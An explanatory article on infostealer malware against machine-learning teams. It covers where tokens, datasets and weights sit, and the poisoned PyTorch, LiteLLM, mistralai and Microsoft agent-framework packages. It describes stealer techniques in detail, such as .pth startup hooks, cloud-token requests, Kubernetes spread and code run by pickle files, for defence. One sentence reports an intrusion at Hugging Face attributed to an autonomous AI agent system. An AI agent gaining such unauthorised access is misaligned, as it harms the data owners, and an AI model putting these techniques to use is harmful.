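# Information-stealing malware against machine-learning systems: theft of training data, models and access tokens

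## What do machine-learning systems hold that a thief would want?

An infostealer is malware designed mainly to collect credentials and files from a machine and send them to an attacker. A credential is anything that proves a person or program is allowed to use a service, such as a password, key or login cookie. Criminals have long used infostealers to take browser passwords, card numbers and cryptocurrency wallets from ordinary computer users. People who build machine-learning systems have these on their laptops too. They also keep datasets, trained models and many keys to rented computers, storage and other companies' AI services.

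### How an infostealer works

One person often writes an infostealer and another uses it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *The silent heist* (2026) describes a trade in which developers rent the program out for a monthly fee, with a control panel and technical support. Other criminals spread it through phishing messages, doctored search results, pirated software and fake browser updates, and most don't much care whom they hit.

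Information-stealing programs always follow roughly the same steps. They run, search known places, bundle what they find and send it out. One well-documented example is LummaC2, which criminals have sold on Russian-language forums since 2022. According to *Threat Actors Deploy LummaC2 Malware to Exfiltrate Sensitive Data from Organizations*, a US government advisory issued by the FBI and CISA in May 2025, the program first contacts the attacker's server and fetches a list of targets. Each entry can specify a path to search, the file types to read, how many folders deep to go and the maximum file size. Separate commands cover browser data. The program uploads what it has copied, and the server can also send commands to take a screenshot, download more malware or delete the program.

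Uploading the stolen data is a form of exfiltration, which OpenSSF's *Exfiltration* (2025), a glossary entry quoting the US standards institute NIST, defines as the unauthorised transfer of information from a system. Criminals call the stolen data a "log" and sell logs through Telegram channels and dark-web markets. Some buyers, known as initial access brokers, check which logins still work and auction those to ransomware gangs and others, so the thief who breaks into a company may never have used the malware.

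LummaC2 searches for files by path, so it doesn't have to recognize a dataset or a neural network. What a machine-learning team could lose therefore depends a good deal on where its tools store files by default, and those defaults are usually the same on every machine.

### What lies where, from raw data to running service

A hypothetical team of four that trains a model to summarise letters between doctors would hold data, model artefacts and credentials. Model artefacts are the files that a training run produces or needs: weights (the numbers the model has learned), checkpoints (copies of the weights saved part-way through), adapters (small sets of extra weights that adjust a larger model) and configuration. The credentials are mostly access tokens, which are strings that a program presents to prove it may use a service. An API key is a long-lived access token.

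A program's access token has to be stored where the program can read it. It may be in an environment variable, which is a named value that the operating system passes to a running program, or in a .env file, a plain-text list of such values in the project folder. Many tools keep their own credential file in the user's home folder. People in a hurry paste tokens into notebooks, which are documents that mix code with its results. Larger files usually go in a storage bucket, a container for files on rented cloud storage. The build pipeline (often called CI/CD) automatically tests, builds and publishes software, and it holds the credentials needed to do so.

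| Stage | Data | Model artefacts | Credentials | Usual places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Raw letters, labels | A downloaded base model, perhaps | Database passwords, keys for a labelling service | .env files, notebooks, laptops |
| Training | Cleaned copies, test sets | Checkpoints, adapters, configuration | Cloud keys, tokens for model-sharing sites | Credential files, environment variables on rented machines |
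| Storage | The full dataset, backups | Final and older weights | Storage keys | Buckets for the files; the keys on every machine that reads them |
| Release | Sample inputs | Weights, scripts, configuration | Publishing tokens | Build pipeline |
| Serving | Users' prompts, answers, logs | A working copy of the weights | Keys for other AI providers, database passwords | The server's environment, suppliers' systems |

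Data collected for training can itself contain credentials. Truffle Security, a company that sells software for finding leaked keys, searched public training data and found 11,496 working keys for AI providers across 1,210 datasets. It also found a working cloud key belonging to a Brazilian lending company. Someone had pasted code containing the key into a chatbot, the conversation went into a public dataset, and about 18 copies followed.

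Systems used for training also hold credential files. Hugging Face runs a large site for sharing models and datasets, and its login command writes the user's token to disk, according to its *Hub Python Library documentation*. A token from a browser login expires, but the software renews it for as long as the user keeps using it. The token and the cache of downloaded files are stored in the same folder by default, according to Hugging Face's *Environment variables*. Users can instead put the token in an environment variable for servers and build pipelines, or write it directly into the code for testing, according to a University of Virginia guide. Writing tokens into code is probably riskiest in notebooks, because colleagues share the whole file.

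The command-line tool for AWS, Amazon's cloud business, also reads its keys from plain-text files. AWS advises against long-term keys, which never expire, but still accepts them. A team using a rented machine can do without a key file because the machine supplies temporary credentials, but code running on the machine, including malware, can get these credentials too.

If a team rents training as a service, some artefacts stay with the supplier. Fireworks AI, which trains and runs models for other companies, keeps intermediate checkpoints for 30 days so that customers can restart a job. It also keeps records about requests for 30 days.

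By the storage stage, everything of value has collected in one or two buckets, so it matters how many machines hold credentials for them. Some of these machines are easy to overlook, such as a server running MLflow, a program that records training runs. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-4035*, a notice of a flaw in MLflow, lists credentials for cloud-stored artefacts among the secrets that an attacker could extract from the server's environment.

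*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) describes how sites such as Hugging Face distribute scripts and configuration along with a released model's weights. Many teams also publish code to a package registry, a public store from which developers install software (PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript). The publishing tokens are worth stealing because they allow a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or a supplier they already trust.

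Once the model is serving users, its logs fill with letters from real clinics. The server may also hold keys for other AI providers, and the team may have given copies of those keys to outside services. Braintrust, which helps companies evaluate AI products, asked its customers to replace such keys after a breach in May 2026. Jaime Blasco of the security firm Nudge Security told SecurityWeek that every tool of this sort "becomes a credential warehouse".

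Developers' laptops also hold secrets. Rubín, in *Infostealers Have Found a New Target*, examined the local files of AI coding assistants and found access tokens, past conversations and settings for connected tools, in predictable places and sometimes in plain text. The conversations can contain source code, the names of internal machines and any passwords the developer pasted in. A thief who takes these files may get both login credentials and a description of the systems they give access to.

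### Why the token is often worth more than the file

Many of these credentials are bearer tokens. Under the internet standard for their use, *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), anyone who holds a token can use it to access the associated resources without further proof.

Suppose a team keeps its training data, 4 million letters, in one storage bucket. An engineer has copied 20,000 of them to her laptop to test a cleaning script. The same project folder contains a .env file with a storage token that can read the whole bucket. An infostealer takes both the letters and the token. The copied letters are only half a percent of the collection, but until someone revokes the token, it gives access to all 4 million, any checkpoints saved in the same bucket, and anything the team uploads later. If the token also permits writing, the thief can change the training data. The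 thief can also download everything directly from the bucket, without going through the laptop, where somebody might have noticed the transfer.

Something close to this happened in the Fireworks AI breaches of October 2026. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that a single key that the code-editor company Cursor had issued to Fireworks opened a storage bucket containing records of work by Cursor's coding agents.

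File size can also affect what malware steals. LummaC2's target list can set a maximum file size, and a credential file of a few hundred bytes will fall under almost any limit, while a checkpoint of several gigabytes probably won't. Thieves also targeted credentials with the malware they slipped into LiteLLM, a Python library for calling AI models, in March 2026. The public advisory, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), lists environment variables, .env files, SSH keys (used to log in to remote machines), credentials for code repositories, database settings, command histories and cloud secret stores among the malware's targets. The list may not be complete, but it doesn't include weights or datasets.

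The equivalent of an API key for people is a session token, often a browser cookie, which keeps a user logged in. A thief can reuse it without the password. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that some of these cookies last for days, and that they can get a thief past multi-factor authentication (a second check, such as a code on a phone) because the user has already passed it. Boyton and Sancho, in *From Stealers to Systems*, argue that because of such checks, logs with only passwords in them fail more often and lose value, so sellers go after cookies and tokens. There is usually no second check on an API key, because the program presenting it has no phone to receive a code.

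Tokens vary in value. One that reads a single folder and expires in an hour may be worth less than the 20,000 letters beside it, and a service can refuse requests from unfamiliar network addresses. A thief who has the finished model's file doesn't need a token to use it.

### Four things that are easy to confuse

Malware that steals from machine-learning systems is defined by what it steals. It runs on a machine where someone builds or serves models, and takes data, artefacts or credentials from it.

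Some malware is linked to AI only by its lure. The Australian agency gives a composite case in which an employee downloads what she thinks is Notepad++, a text editor, and gets an infostealer that sends off her work password. If the installer had a chatbot's name on it, the same theft would be described as AI-related. If the employee were also a machine-learning engineer with cloud keys on her laptop, the malware would both use AI as a lure and be able to steal access to machine-learning systems.

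A thief can also log in with a stolen credential without running malware on the victim's systems. The intrusion looks like ordinary use of a valid account, which often delays its discovery. The credential may have come from an infostealer on somebody's home computer, a careless upload of code or a supplier, and outsiders often can't tell which. Defenders need to know the source, because antivirus software on a server won't stop someone from logging in with a valid key.

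Model extraction is a way to copy a model without breaking into the server. The copier sends a great many queries to a model that is open to users and trains another model on the answers. The result is an imitation, because the original weights never leave the server. Almost the only connection with infostealers is that a stolen API key lets the copier charge the queries to the key's owner.

### Three grades of evidence

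The best evidence that a theft happened is the victim's own statement, since a company has little to gain from inventing a breach. Mercor, which provides training data to large AI companies, confirmed one in the spring of 2026, as reported by Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. In Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) the company acknowledged unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several service credentials. (It attributed that intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system, so a victim's statement about stolen credentials is not yet evidence of an infostealer.)

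First statements are a much weaker guide to how much was lost. Fireworks AI initially reported no evidence of access to customers' models or datasets. It later said that datasets and incomplete models had been accessed for a limited set of accounts, according to TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*. After another compromise of LiteLLM in October 2026, Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues (2026) conceded in *Contained* that some of their status updates from the day before had been inaccurate or incomplete. The statement that Mercor's breach "may have exposed" sensitive data also leaves open whether anyone took the data.

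An analyst who takes apart a captured copy of the malware can establish what it looks for and where it sends what it finds, but not that anyone lost anything. Rubín likewise warns that his firm's figures count detections rather than successful infections.

Most such analysis comes from companies that sell security products. Rubín's employer, Gen Digital, owns the Norton and Avast antivirus brands, and Boyton and Sancho work for Trend Micro. Even the FBI and CISA relied on private-sector statistics for their count of LummaC2 logs on sale, which was more than 21,000 listings in three months of 2024, and they credit the security firm ReliaQuest with contributing to the advisory. These firms have the malware samples because their products catch them, so it's hard to see who else would do the work, but they also do better business when customers are worried. Nobody outside a company can check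 its count of affected machines, so that count deserves less trust than a finding that a given program reads a given folder, which another analyst with the same file can check.

An unverified claim by a thief is the weakest of the three, because claiming to have a lot of data makes it easier to sell the data and extort victims. In August 2026 a group claimed to have nearly a million files from Uber Freight, Uber's logistics arm. The company confirmed that intruders had entered some of its systems but did not verify the claim about the files, Gil reported in *Hackers Stole Thousands of Uber Drivers’ Data Through an AI Startup*.

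## How do poisoned software packages steal from ML developers?

Developers install most of the code in a machine-learning project from package registries. Each package usually requires others, called dependencies, which have dependencies of their own. Someone who installs one tool for building chatbots may get dozens of packages she has never heard of. All of them run with her permissions, so malicious code in any of them can read her keys and data.

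Attackers mostly enter this chain by uploading a fake package under a name that the installer will pick, or by gaining publishing access to the real one. Whether the malicious code runs at installation or only when the package is used also matters, because people install many packages they never use.

### A false package in PyTorch, December 2022

PyTorch is a library that many researchers use to build and train neural networks. Besides stable releases, its developers publish a "nightly" build for people who want the latest changes. In December 2022, the nightly build for Linux depended on a package called torchtriton, which the developers kept on their own server. They hadn't registered the name on PyPI, so an attacker was able to register it without breaking into any of PyTorch's systems. The usual installation command made pip, Python's standard installer, look in both places, and pip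 gave priority to the copy on PyPI. Security researchers call this dependency confusion.

People who installed the nightly build with pip between 25 and 30 December got the false package. According to a notice PyTorch's developers published at the time, it contained a program that collected the machine's name, username and environment variables. The program also read the list of user accounts, the settings for Git (which tracks changes to code), SSH keys and the first 1,000 files in the user's home folder. It sent all this out in encrypted DNS queries. DNS is the system that turns web names into network addresses, and many firewalls let its traffic through.

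The program uploaded only files smaller than 99,999 bytes, so it would have taken keys but left most checkpoints behind, as LummaC2 would with a size limit.

The code ran only when a program imported the package. PyTorch didn't import it by default, so some people who installed the false package probably lost nothing. The uploader later claimed to be a security researcher who had deleted the data, but nobody else could check this. PyTorch's developers renamed the dependency and registered the new name on PyPI themselves.

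### How a security scanner led to LiteLLM

The attack on LiteLLM in March 2026 began at Aqua Security, the company that maintains Trivy, a free program that scans software for known weaknesses. Thousands of projects run Trivy in their build pipelines, where it needs to read configuration files and environment variables. A tampered version can therefore read the pipeline's secrets without doing anything that looks unusual.

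The fullest account of what followed is Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor*. In late February, someone using the name MegaGame10418 exploited a misconfigured workflow in Trivy's build pipeline and took an access token for one of Aqua's automated accounts. Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and started revoking its credentials and issuing new ones. It didn't replace them all at once, and it later conceded that "attackers may have been privy to refreshed tokens". An intruder with one credential that still works can sometimes use it to read the replacements for the others.

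On 19 March a criminal group known as TeamPCP used credentials that were still valid to change the code that Trivy's users received. Projects usually request a tool by a version label, called a tag, and anyone who controls the tool's repository can point the tag at different code. TeamPCP redirected 76 of the 77 tags for the component that runs Trivy on GitHub, and all seven tags for the component that installs it. A project that had requested the same version for months now got a credential stealer. The real scan still ran afterwards and produced normal output, according to an analysis by the security firm CrowdStrike, so the results gave developers no reason to worry.

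The credentials TeamPCP took from these pipelines gave it access to more projects. On 20 March the group released a worm (malware that spreads by itself) on npm. The worm looked for npm publishing tokens, listed the packages each token gave access to, and published infected versions of them. It infected 28 packages from one publisher in under a minute. On 22 March the group uploaded fake copies of Trivy to Docker Hub, a public store of ready-packaged programs, and a day later it took over a scanner made by the security company Checkmarx.

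LiteLLM's build pipeline also ran Trivy. The tampered scanner found the token that LiteLLM used to publish to PyPI, and LiteLLM's maintainer confirmed that this was how the attackers got in. FutureSearch, whose researcher discovered the malicious release, had attributed it to hijacked maintainer accounts, but the maintainer's explanation fits the rest of the attack chain better. The difference matters because changing a maintainer's password may not disable a stolen publishing token.

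Trend Micro doesn't think TeamPCP set out to attack AI systems. LiteLLM happened to use a scanner that the group had already taken over. It was still very valuable to the attackers, because the library can also run as an AI gateway, a server that passes requests to several AI providers and stores the keys for all of them. Many other AI tools install LiteLLM as a dependency, including MLflow and the agent-building framework CrewAI. The cloud-security firm Wiz found it in 36% of the cloud environments it analysed, although not all of those would have had a malicious version.

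### Two versions, thirteen minutes apart

The attackers published LiteLLM 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and version 1.82.8 at 10:52. Neither went through LiteLLM's normal release process.

In LiteLLM 1.82.7, the attackers put the malicious code in the file that runs the gateway. Willison (2026) explains in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that this code had no effect until a program imported the package. Someone who installed LiteLLM only because another tool required it, and never used the gateway, would probably have been unaffected.

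Version 1.82.8 kept that code and added a startup hook, a file that Python processes each time it starts, so its code runs even if no program imports the package. Before running the user's program, Python looks in the folder where it keeps installed packages for files whose names end in .pth. These files mostly list other folders where Python should look for code, but Python also executes any line in them that begins with an import instruction. Legitimate packages use this to adjust Python's settings.

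Suppose an engineer installs an agent-building tool that also installs LiteLLM. She doesn't know it's there, and none of her programs call it. If she has version 1.82.8, the malware runs the next time she starts Python, whether by opening a notebook, running a test or using pip. Her code editor may also trigger it, because many editors start Python in the background to check for mistakes. Version 1.82.7 would probably not have affected her, because she never used the library.

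Python's developers have known about this risk for years. The security firm Volexity had already seen attackers abuse .pth files in intrusions that exploited a 2024 software flaw. Recent versions of Python skip hidden .pth files, but a proposal to stop Python executing code in any .pth file remains unresolved because the change would break software that relies on the feature.

### What the malware collected

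The collecting program looked for far more than the files listed in the public advisory. It searched up to six folders deep for .env files, and looked for VPN keys, the private keys that websites use to prove their identity, and ten kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. The environment variables on a LiteLLM server would typically include keys for the AI providers its owner used.

The program copied what it found on the disk, but it also used stolen keys to collect more secrets. If it found AWS keys among the environment variables, it immediately logged in to AWS's two services for storing secrets and requested the contents. A team that had moved its database password from a .env file into one of these services, as security guides recommend, could still have lost it. The program also requested a rented machine's temporary credentials from AWS.

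The malware then encrypted everything so that only the attackers could decrypt it, and uploaded it to a server whose name resembled LiteLLM's own. This encryption prevents other thieves from reading the stolen data and victims who recorded the traffic from working out what they lost.

Trend Micro reports that the code activated if it found a sign that it was running on GitHub's build service. It must also have activated elsewhere, because the same analysis describes separate behaviour for machines outside build pipelines, and the attack was discovered on a machine where someone was trying out a plugin.

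### From one machine to a cluster

Larger organisations often run their programs on Kubernetes, which manages a group of machines called a cluster and decides which machine runs each program. Programs in a cluster can hold credentials for accessing Kubernetes itself. The malware looked for these credentials and, if they had broad enough permissions, used them to request every secret stored in the cluster.

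Then it tried to spread by listing all the machines in the cluster and instructing Kubernetes to start a program on each one, with full access to that machine's disk. This program installed a backdoor, which checked the attackers' server about every 50 minutes for more software to run. A cluster that trains models may have dozens of machines with access to the same datasets, so one carelessly granted permission could have exposed every machine.

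Trend Micro found the ability to spread in the malware's code but lists it as not confirmed in use. The firm is similarly cautious about the backdoor. The backdoor ignored any reply containing the word "youtube", and when analysts looked at the attackers' server, it was returning the address of a YouTube video. The attackers had in effect switched off every backdoor still contacting it. They may have noticed the investigation or already obtained what they wanted.

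### Discovery

A bug in the malware, rather than an alert from a security product, led to its discovery. Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, was testing a plugin for the code editor Cursor that had installed LiteLLM as an indirect dependency. The malware's startup hook launched another copy of Python, which processed the hook again and launched another, until the machine ran out of memory. Other engineers saw their LiteLLM servers crash in the same way. Trend Micro estimates that the theft could have continued for days or weeks without this bug.

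Someone then reported the malicious file on LiteLLM's GitHub page. Within minutes, 121 hijacked GitHub accounts became active, and the security firm StepSecurity counted at least 196 automated comments under the report, mostly generic praise and presumably meant to bury the warning. Several projects that depended on LiteLLM still blocked the affected versions the same day, and PyPI quarantined both, which stopped people from installing them.

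Reports differ on how long that took, from about 40 minutes to several hours. Willison wrote the same day that the window was "just a few hours". Trend Micro gives about three hours, but counts them from publication in one place and from the first community reports in another. Both can be roughly right only if the first reports came very soon after publication. A team checking its own installation records should use the longest figure, since replacing some keys unnecessarily does little harm.

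Less is known about what the thieves did with the credentials. When Trend Micro published its analysis, nobody had publicly confirmed that the attackers had successfully used any of them. Mercor later linked its own breach to the LiteLLM attack.

### Who is TeamPCP?

There is fairly strong evidence that one group was behind the March attacks. The malware in Trivy and in the Checkmarx scanner used the same public key to encrypt stolen data, and both put that data in an archive with the group's initials in its name. A copycat could have added the initials, but the shared key is stronger evidence because only someone with the matching private key could read the data.

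TeamPCP's members are harder to identify. Trend Micro judged with moderate confidence that TeamPCP was a small criminal team familiar with Western internet culture, partly because of jokes in the code. Trend Micro found victims in telecommunications, online payments, recruitment and other industries, and concluded that the group broke into whatever systems were vulnerable and sold the access. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that Australian police have since charged two men they allege are members. These allegations wouldn't by themselves show who wrote the malware or who still holds the stolen credentials.

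### Mistral's package and the attacks of May and June

On 11 May 2026 attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages. One was version 2.4.6 of mistralai, which developers use to call Mistral AI's models. The malicious code ran when a program imported mistralai, as with LiteLLM 1.82.7. LiteLLM (2026) published a short notice about the malicious version, mainly to reassure customers that its own software didn't use the package.

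In the same wave, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center, attackers used credentials stolen on 11 May to publish a malicious extension for a popular code editor a week later. The same operator also planted a malicious version of durabletask, a Microsoft package for long-running programs, on PyPI. The Hacker News (2026) attributes the durabletask attack to TeamPCP and describes the malware as an information stealer for Linux systems.

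Attackers used startup hooks again in June. Phoenix Security's *Miasma Worm Reaches Microsoft Azure and PyPI* describes 19 PyPI packages that carried a credential stealer in a startup hook. In October, another attacker poisoned a LiteLLM release in the same way, using a key that the company had exposed months earlier and never revoked. Startup hooks run without an import, so attackers have little reason to go back to code that waits for one.

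### Microsoft's agent-framework, November 2026

Agent Framework is Microsoft's free toolkit for building AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks in several steps. On 17 November someone published two malicious versions of its PyPI package, agent-framework. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026) reports that version 1.26.1 appeared at 20:35 UTC and version 1.26.2 at 21:08. PyPI had already quarantined 1.26.1 when the attacker uploaded 1.26.2, so the quarantine evidently did not stop the attacker from publishing.

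Both versions used a startup hook. They still depended on the framework's genuine core, so everything kept working while the stealer ran in the background. The attacker labelled the malicious code as diagnostics, which companies often include in software to learn how people use it. Version 1.26.2 used different file names, so a search for the files in 1.26.1 would have missed it.

The malware read environment variables whose names suggested a secret, including those of up to 300 other running programs. It also copied .env files and credential files for Azure (Microsoft's cloud business), Git, npm, Docker and Hugging Face. This list is narrower than in the LiteLLM attack, with no cryptocurrency wallets reported. The security firm Endor Labs thought the malware mainly targeted build pipelines and programs running on Azure.

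#### Asking the cloud for new tokens

Besides passwords and keys, the malware sought temporary cloud credentials. Azure, like AWS, can supply these to a rented machine. Any program on the machine can use this feature, which Azure calls a managed identity, to get a token. The malware requested tokens for 12 Azure services, including file storage, the store for secrets, and the AI and machine-learning services.

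Build pipelines can get access tokens in a similar way. The company that runs the pipeline issues a signed OIDC token that identifies the project whose job is running. Azure exchanges the OIDC token for an access token if the customer has told Azure to trust that project. Version 1.26.1 requested an OIDC token from Azure DevOps, Microsoft's build service, and version 1.26.2 also tried to get one from GitHub.

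If such a request succeeds, the usual advice to replace all stored secrets won't be enough. SafeDep, a security firm quoted in The Hacker News' *Attackers Compromise Microsoft's Agent Framework PyPI Package to Steal Cloud Credentials* (2026), pointed out that this doesn't affect tokens the platform has newly issued. The victim also has to check what the machine's identity was allowed to do. Eric Paulsen of Coder, which sells software for development environments, told Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) that a build system able to request tokens "is itself a credential".

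It isn't clear that any of these requests worked. StepSecurity cautioned that the code only attempts them, and said it had no confirmation that any platform had issued a token. The security firm JFrog found that the request to Azure DevOps was malformed and would have failed, according to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026), a news site's summary of other people's research. JFrog added that the pipeline's existing access token could still have leaked through the environment variables.

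#### What Microsoft found

Nobody has publicly explained how the attacker got publishing access. Read noticed that the project's GitHub repository had no release for 1.26.1 and that its main branch didn't contain the malicious code. Microsoft also normally publishes each version in two formats with a matching core package, but 1.26.1 came in one format with no new core package. This suggests the attacker uploaded the files straight to PyPI. A stolen publishing token would explain the access, as it did in the durabletask attack in May, but Read found no link between the two attacks.

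Microsoft said little at first and made some repositories private while it investigated. The technology news site The Register suggested that an intruder might have got into an administrator's account, but nobody has confirmed this. The opinion article *AI Writes The Code, Who Controls The Update?* (Eurasia Review, 2026) reports that Microsoft reopened the repository on 30 November and said the malicious code had been in the published packages, not in the source. That agrees with Read's observations but still doesn't explain the publishing rights.

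The company recommends that users rebuild affected environments and renew any credentials that may have been exposed, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026). Going back to the clean version isn't enough. JFrog pointed out that even removing the package with the usual uninstall command runs the malware again, because the command starts Python.

| | LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | mistralai 2.4.6 | agent-framework 1.26.1 and 1.26.2 |
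|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 24 March 2026 | 11 May 2026 | 17 November 2026 |
| Entry | Publishing token stolen through Trivy | Part of a wave across npm and PyPI | Unexplained, probably a direct upload to PyPI |
| Trigger | Import in 1.82.7, import or Python startup in 1.82.8 | Import | Python startup |
| Targets | Cloud, database and AI provider keys, SSH keys, Kubernetes secrets, wallets | Credentials | Azure and build-pipeline credentials, Hugging Face tokens, new identity tokens |
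| Time online | From 40 minutes to several hours, depending on the report | Unclear | About 31 and 8 minutes |
| Known victims | Mercor | LiteLLM says it was not affected | No named victim, at most 50 captured uploads |

### How many downloads, and how many victims?

People downloaded the poisoned versions of agent-framework an estimated 160 to 190 times. TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (2026) gives an average of about 287 downloads an hour, and says that PyPI removed version 1.26.1 after 31 minutes and version 1.26.2 after about eight. At that rate, the combined 39 minutes would give roughly 190 downloads. TechRadar's own figure of around 150 matches the 31 minutes alone. Using Read's figure of 41,000 downloads a week, the full 39 minutes would give about 160.

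These figures are averages over whole days and weeks. The attack took place on a Tuesday afternoon in the United States, when the download rate may have been higher. The average also counts downloads of every version, and a project that had pinned its dependency to 1.26.0 would still have downloaded that version during the attack.

A package's download count can be higher or lower than its number of victims. Many PyPI downloads come from automated systems, such as security companies' scanners and servers that keep copies of the whole registry. A build pipeline may download the same package again for every job, so one team can account for 20 downloads. Some machines that download the package never start Python again or have nothing worth stealing, and a firewall may block the upload from others. But if a company downloads a package once and builds it into an image that it runs on 50 servers,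 PyPI records a single download.

For agent-framework, the number of uploads of stolen data is better evidence than download figures. The attacker collected the data through the free tier of a public service for testing web requests, which accepts at most 100 requests for each address. Read confirmed that the attacker's address had captured no more than 50. The malware could send its data again whenever Python restarted, so the uploads may have come from fewer machines. Even one upload could lead to a serious breach if it contained a working key to a company's entire cloud account.

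LiteLLM's figures are far larger and harder to interpret. People downloaded it about 3.4 million times a day in March, or roughly 140,000 times an hour. At that rate, there would be about 94,000 downloads in forty minutes and 425,000 in three hours. A figure of 500,000 affected environments has circulated for this attack, but it should count as unverified. It is close to the number of downloads expected in three and a half hours at the average rate, which may be a coincidence.

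The October attack on LiteLLM suggests that such multiplication can greatly overestimate downloads. The malicious version was on PyPI for about two hours, and Martin reports that Wiz put its downloads at about 49,000. At March's average rate, there would have been over 280,000, almost six times as many. The rate may have changed by October, so the comparison is rough. If a similar proportion applied to agent-framework, about 30 of the estimated 190 downloads would have been of a malicious version, which is at least compatible with 50 or fewer captured uploads.

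## Can downloading a model install an infostealer?

Downloading a model does not run any code. Most of a model is a long list of numbers, and the download only copies them. An infostealer can start only when somebody opens the model file or runs a program that came with it. A model should therefore be safer than a poisoned software package, which can run code when it is installed or imported.

Downloading a model can lead to an infostealer infection in three ways. The model file may contain code that Python runs when it loads the file. The loading software may run extra code from the model's repository (the online folder that holds the model), if the user has allowed it. Or the model's web page may include instructions to run a script. The method the attacker used determines whether a person who downloaded a malicious model has an infected machine.

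### How a pickle file runs code

Pickle is Python's own format for saving objects, including trained models. A pickle file holds a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved object. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how Python follows these instructions. Most create something simple, such as a number or a list, but one kind makes Python look up a function by name, and another makes it call that function with arguments from the file. The result becomes part of the rebuilt object.

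Honest developers also use pickle files to call functions, and a library may have its own function for reading weights into memory. But whoever writes the file chooses the function, and can choose one that runs operating-system commands. Those commands run with the permissions of the person loading the model, before she has used it. Security researchers have warned about this since 2011, and Hugging Face tells users that pickle makes sharing models potentially dangerous.

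Many people load pickle files without knowing it. PyTorch models usually have names ending in .pt, .pth or .bin, and *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) explains that these files are typically ZIP archives containing a pickle file.

A tampered model can also keep working. In a demonstration published by the SANS Internet Storm Center, a researcher altered a PyTorch model so that loading it also read his Google Cloud credential file. The model still made its usual prediction. He didn't send the credential anywhere, but he noted that a more sophisticated attack could. ModelScan, a free scanner from the security company Protect AI, rated the altered file critical.

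Since version 2.6, PyTorch has by default used a restricted loader that allows only a short list of functions. It stops the simple attack but also rejects some legitimate models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered models only as pickle files, and found that 219 had at least one model the restricted loader would reject. The developers of flair, a library for analysing text, turn the restriction off so that their models will load, which leaves users to rely on scanners and their own judgement.

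### An infostealer inside a PyTorch model

In May 2025 ReversingLabs, a company that sells tools for checking software, found three packages on PyPI that posed as toolkits for Alibaba's AI services but contained no such toolkit. Two of them contained a PyTorch model with a working infostealer in its pickle instructions.

The package's initialisation script loaded the model, so the victim didn't have to. ReversingLabs writes that this happened as soon as the package was installed. OSV's *MAL-2025-5094* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, says it happened when a program imported the package. OSV's account is more likely to be right, since Python normally runs such scripts on import. JFrog's *Malicious AI Models Hit PyPI* (2025) confirms that the malicious code ran while the package was loading the model file.

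The malware took the user's name, the machine's network address and the contents of .gitconfig, a settings file that usually includes a developer's name and email address. It also took the name of the user's organisation from the settings of AliMeeting, a video-meeting program popular in China, so ReversingLabs thinks the targets were probably developers there. The LiteLLM malware collected far more. The attacker may have wanted to find out whose machines were infected before trying anything else.

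The packages appeared on 19 May and were online for less than 24 hours. ReversingLabs estimates that the three were downloaded about 1,600 times in total. The company doesn't know how people were meant to find the packages, but suspects phishing messages.

The attacker could have put the same code in an ordinary Python file. ReversingLabs, which sells a tool that looks for code in models, thinks the attacker chose a model because security tools have traditionally treated models as data and are only starting to check them for code. Three months earlier, the company had found malicious pickle files on Hugging Face itself, but those didn't fully work.

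### What safetensors leaves out

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in September 2022 as a safer alternative to pickle. A safetensors file contains the model's numbers and metadata, such as the name and dimensions of each block of numbers. The loader reads the metadata and copies the numbers into memory. The format has no instruction for looking up or calling a function, so a command hidden in the metadata would only be text.

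A bug in the format's loader could in theory still let a specially made file do harm, as with image or font files. Kellas and colleagues report that the format has been through independent security audits. An attacker would first have to find such a bug, whereas pickle runs code by design.

The drawback is that safetensors doesn't include the model's design, so the user has to get separate software that arranges the numbers.

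Some formats are designed to store the whole model, including its design, without using pickle. Keras, a library for building neural networks, stores the design as plain text and has a "safe mode" that is meant to refuse embedded code. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) found six previously unreported flaws in systems advertised as having this sort of protection, some in Keras's safe mode. Each flaw let a specially made model run code. They also surveyed practitioners and found that reassuring names and documentation strongly affected how safe people felt.

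Researchers disagree about some other formats, such as GGUF, which many people use to run language models. Zhao and colleagues list GGUF among the formats with no known way to inject code, but JFrog (2025), describing its own scanner, warns that some GGUF models can run code when the user prompts them.

Pickle is still common. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. Repositories with only pickle files were downloaded more than 400 million times a month in total. Developers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the old pickle copy beside it. People who adapt a safetensors model sometimes add a pickle file to record their training settings.

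### Code that the user agrees to run

A model with a new design often needs new Python code, which its developers usually put in the repository with the weights. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, downloads and runs this code only if the user turns on an option called trust_remote_code. The code then runs with the user's permissions. Storing the weights in the safetensors format doesn't protect the user, because the malicious code would be in the Python files.

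A thief who stole the developers' access token could replace their model with something else under the same name. A user who downloads it may have good reason to trust the developers, and may even have read their code, but neither protects against this kind of replacement.

Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, counted how many models come with such code. They used a label that Hugging Face puts on these repositories and the names of the Python files that loading software looks for. On Hugging Face, they found such code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 repositories (1.74%), including DeepSeek-R1, one of the best-known open models of 2025.

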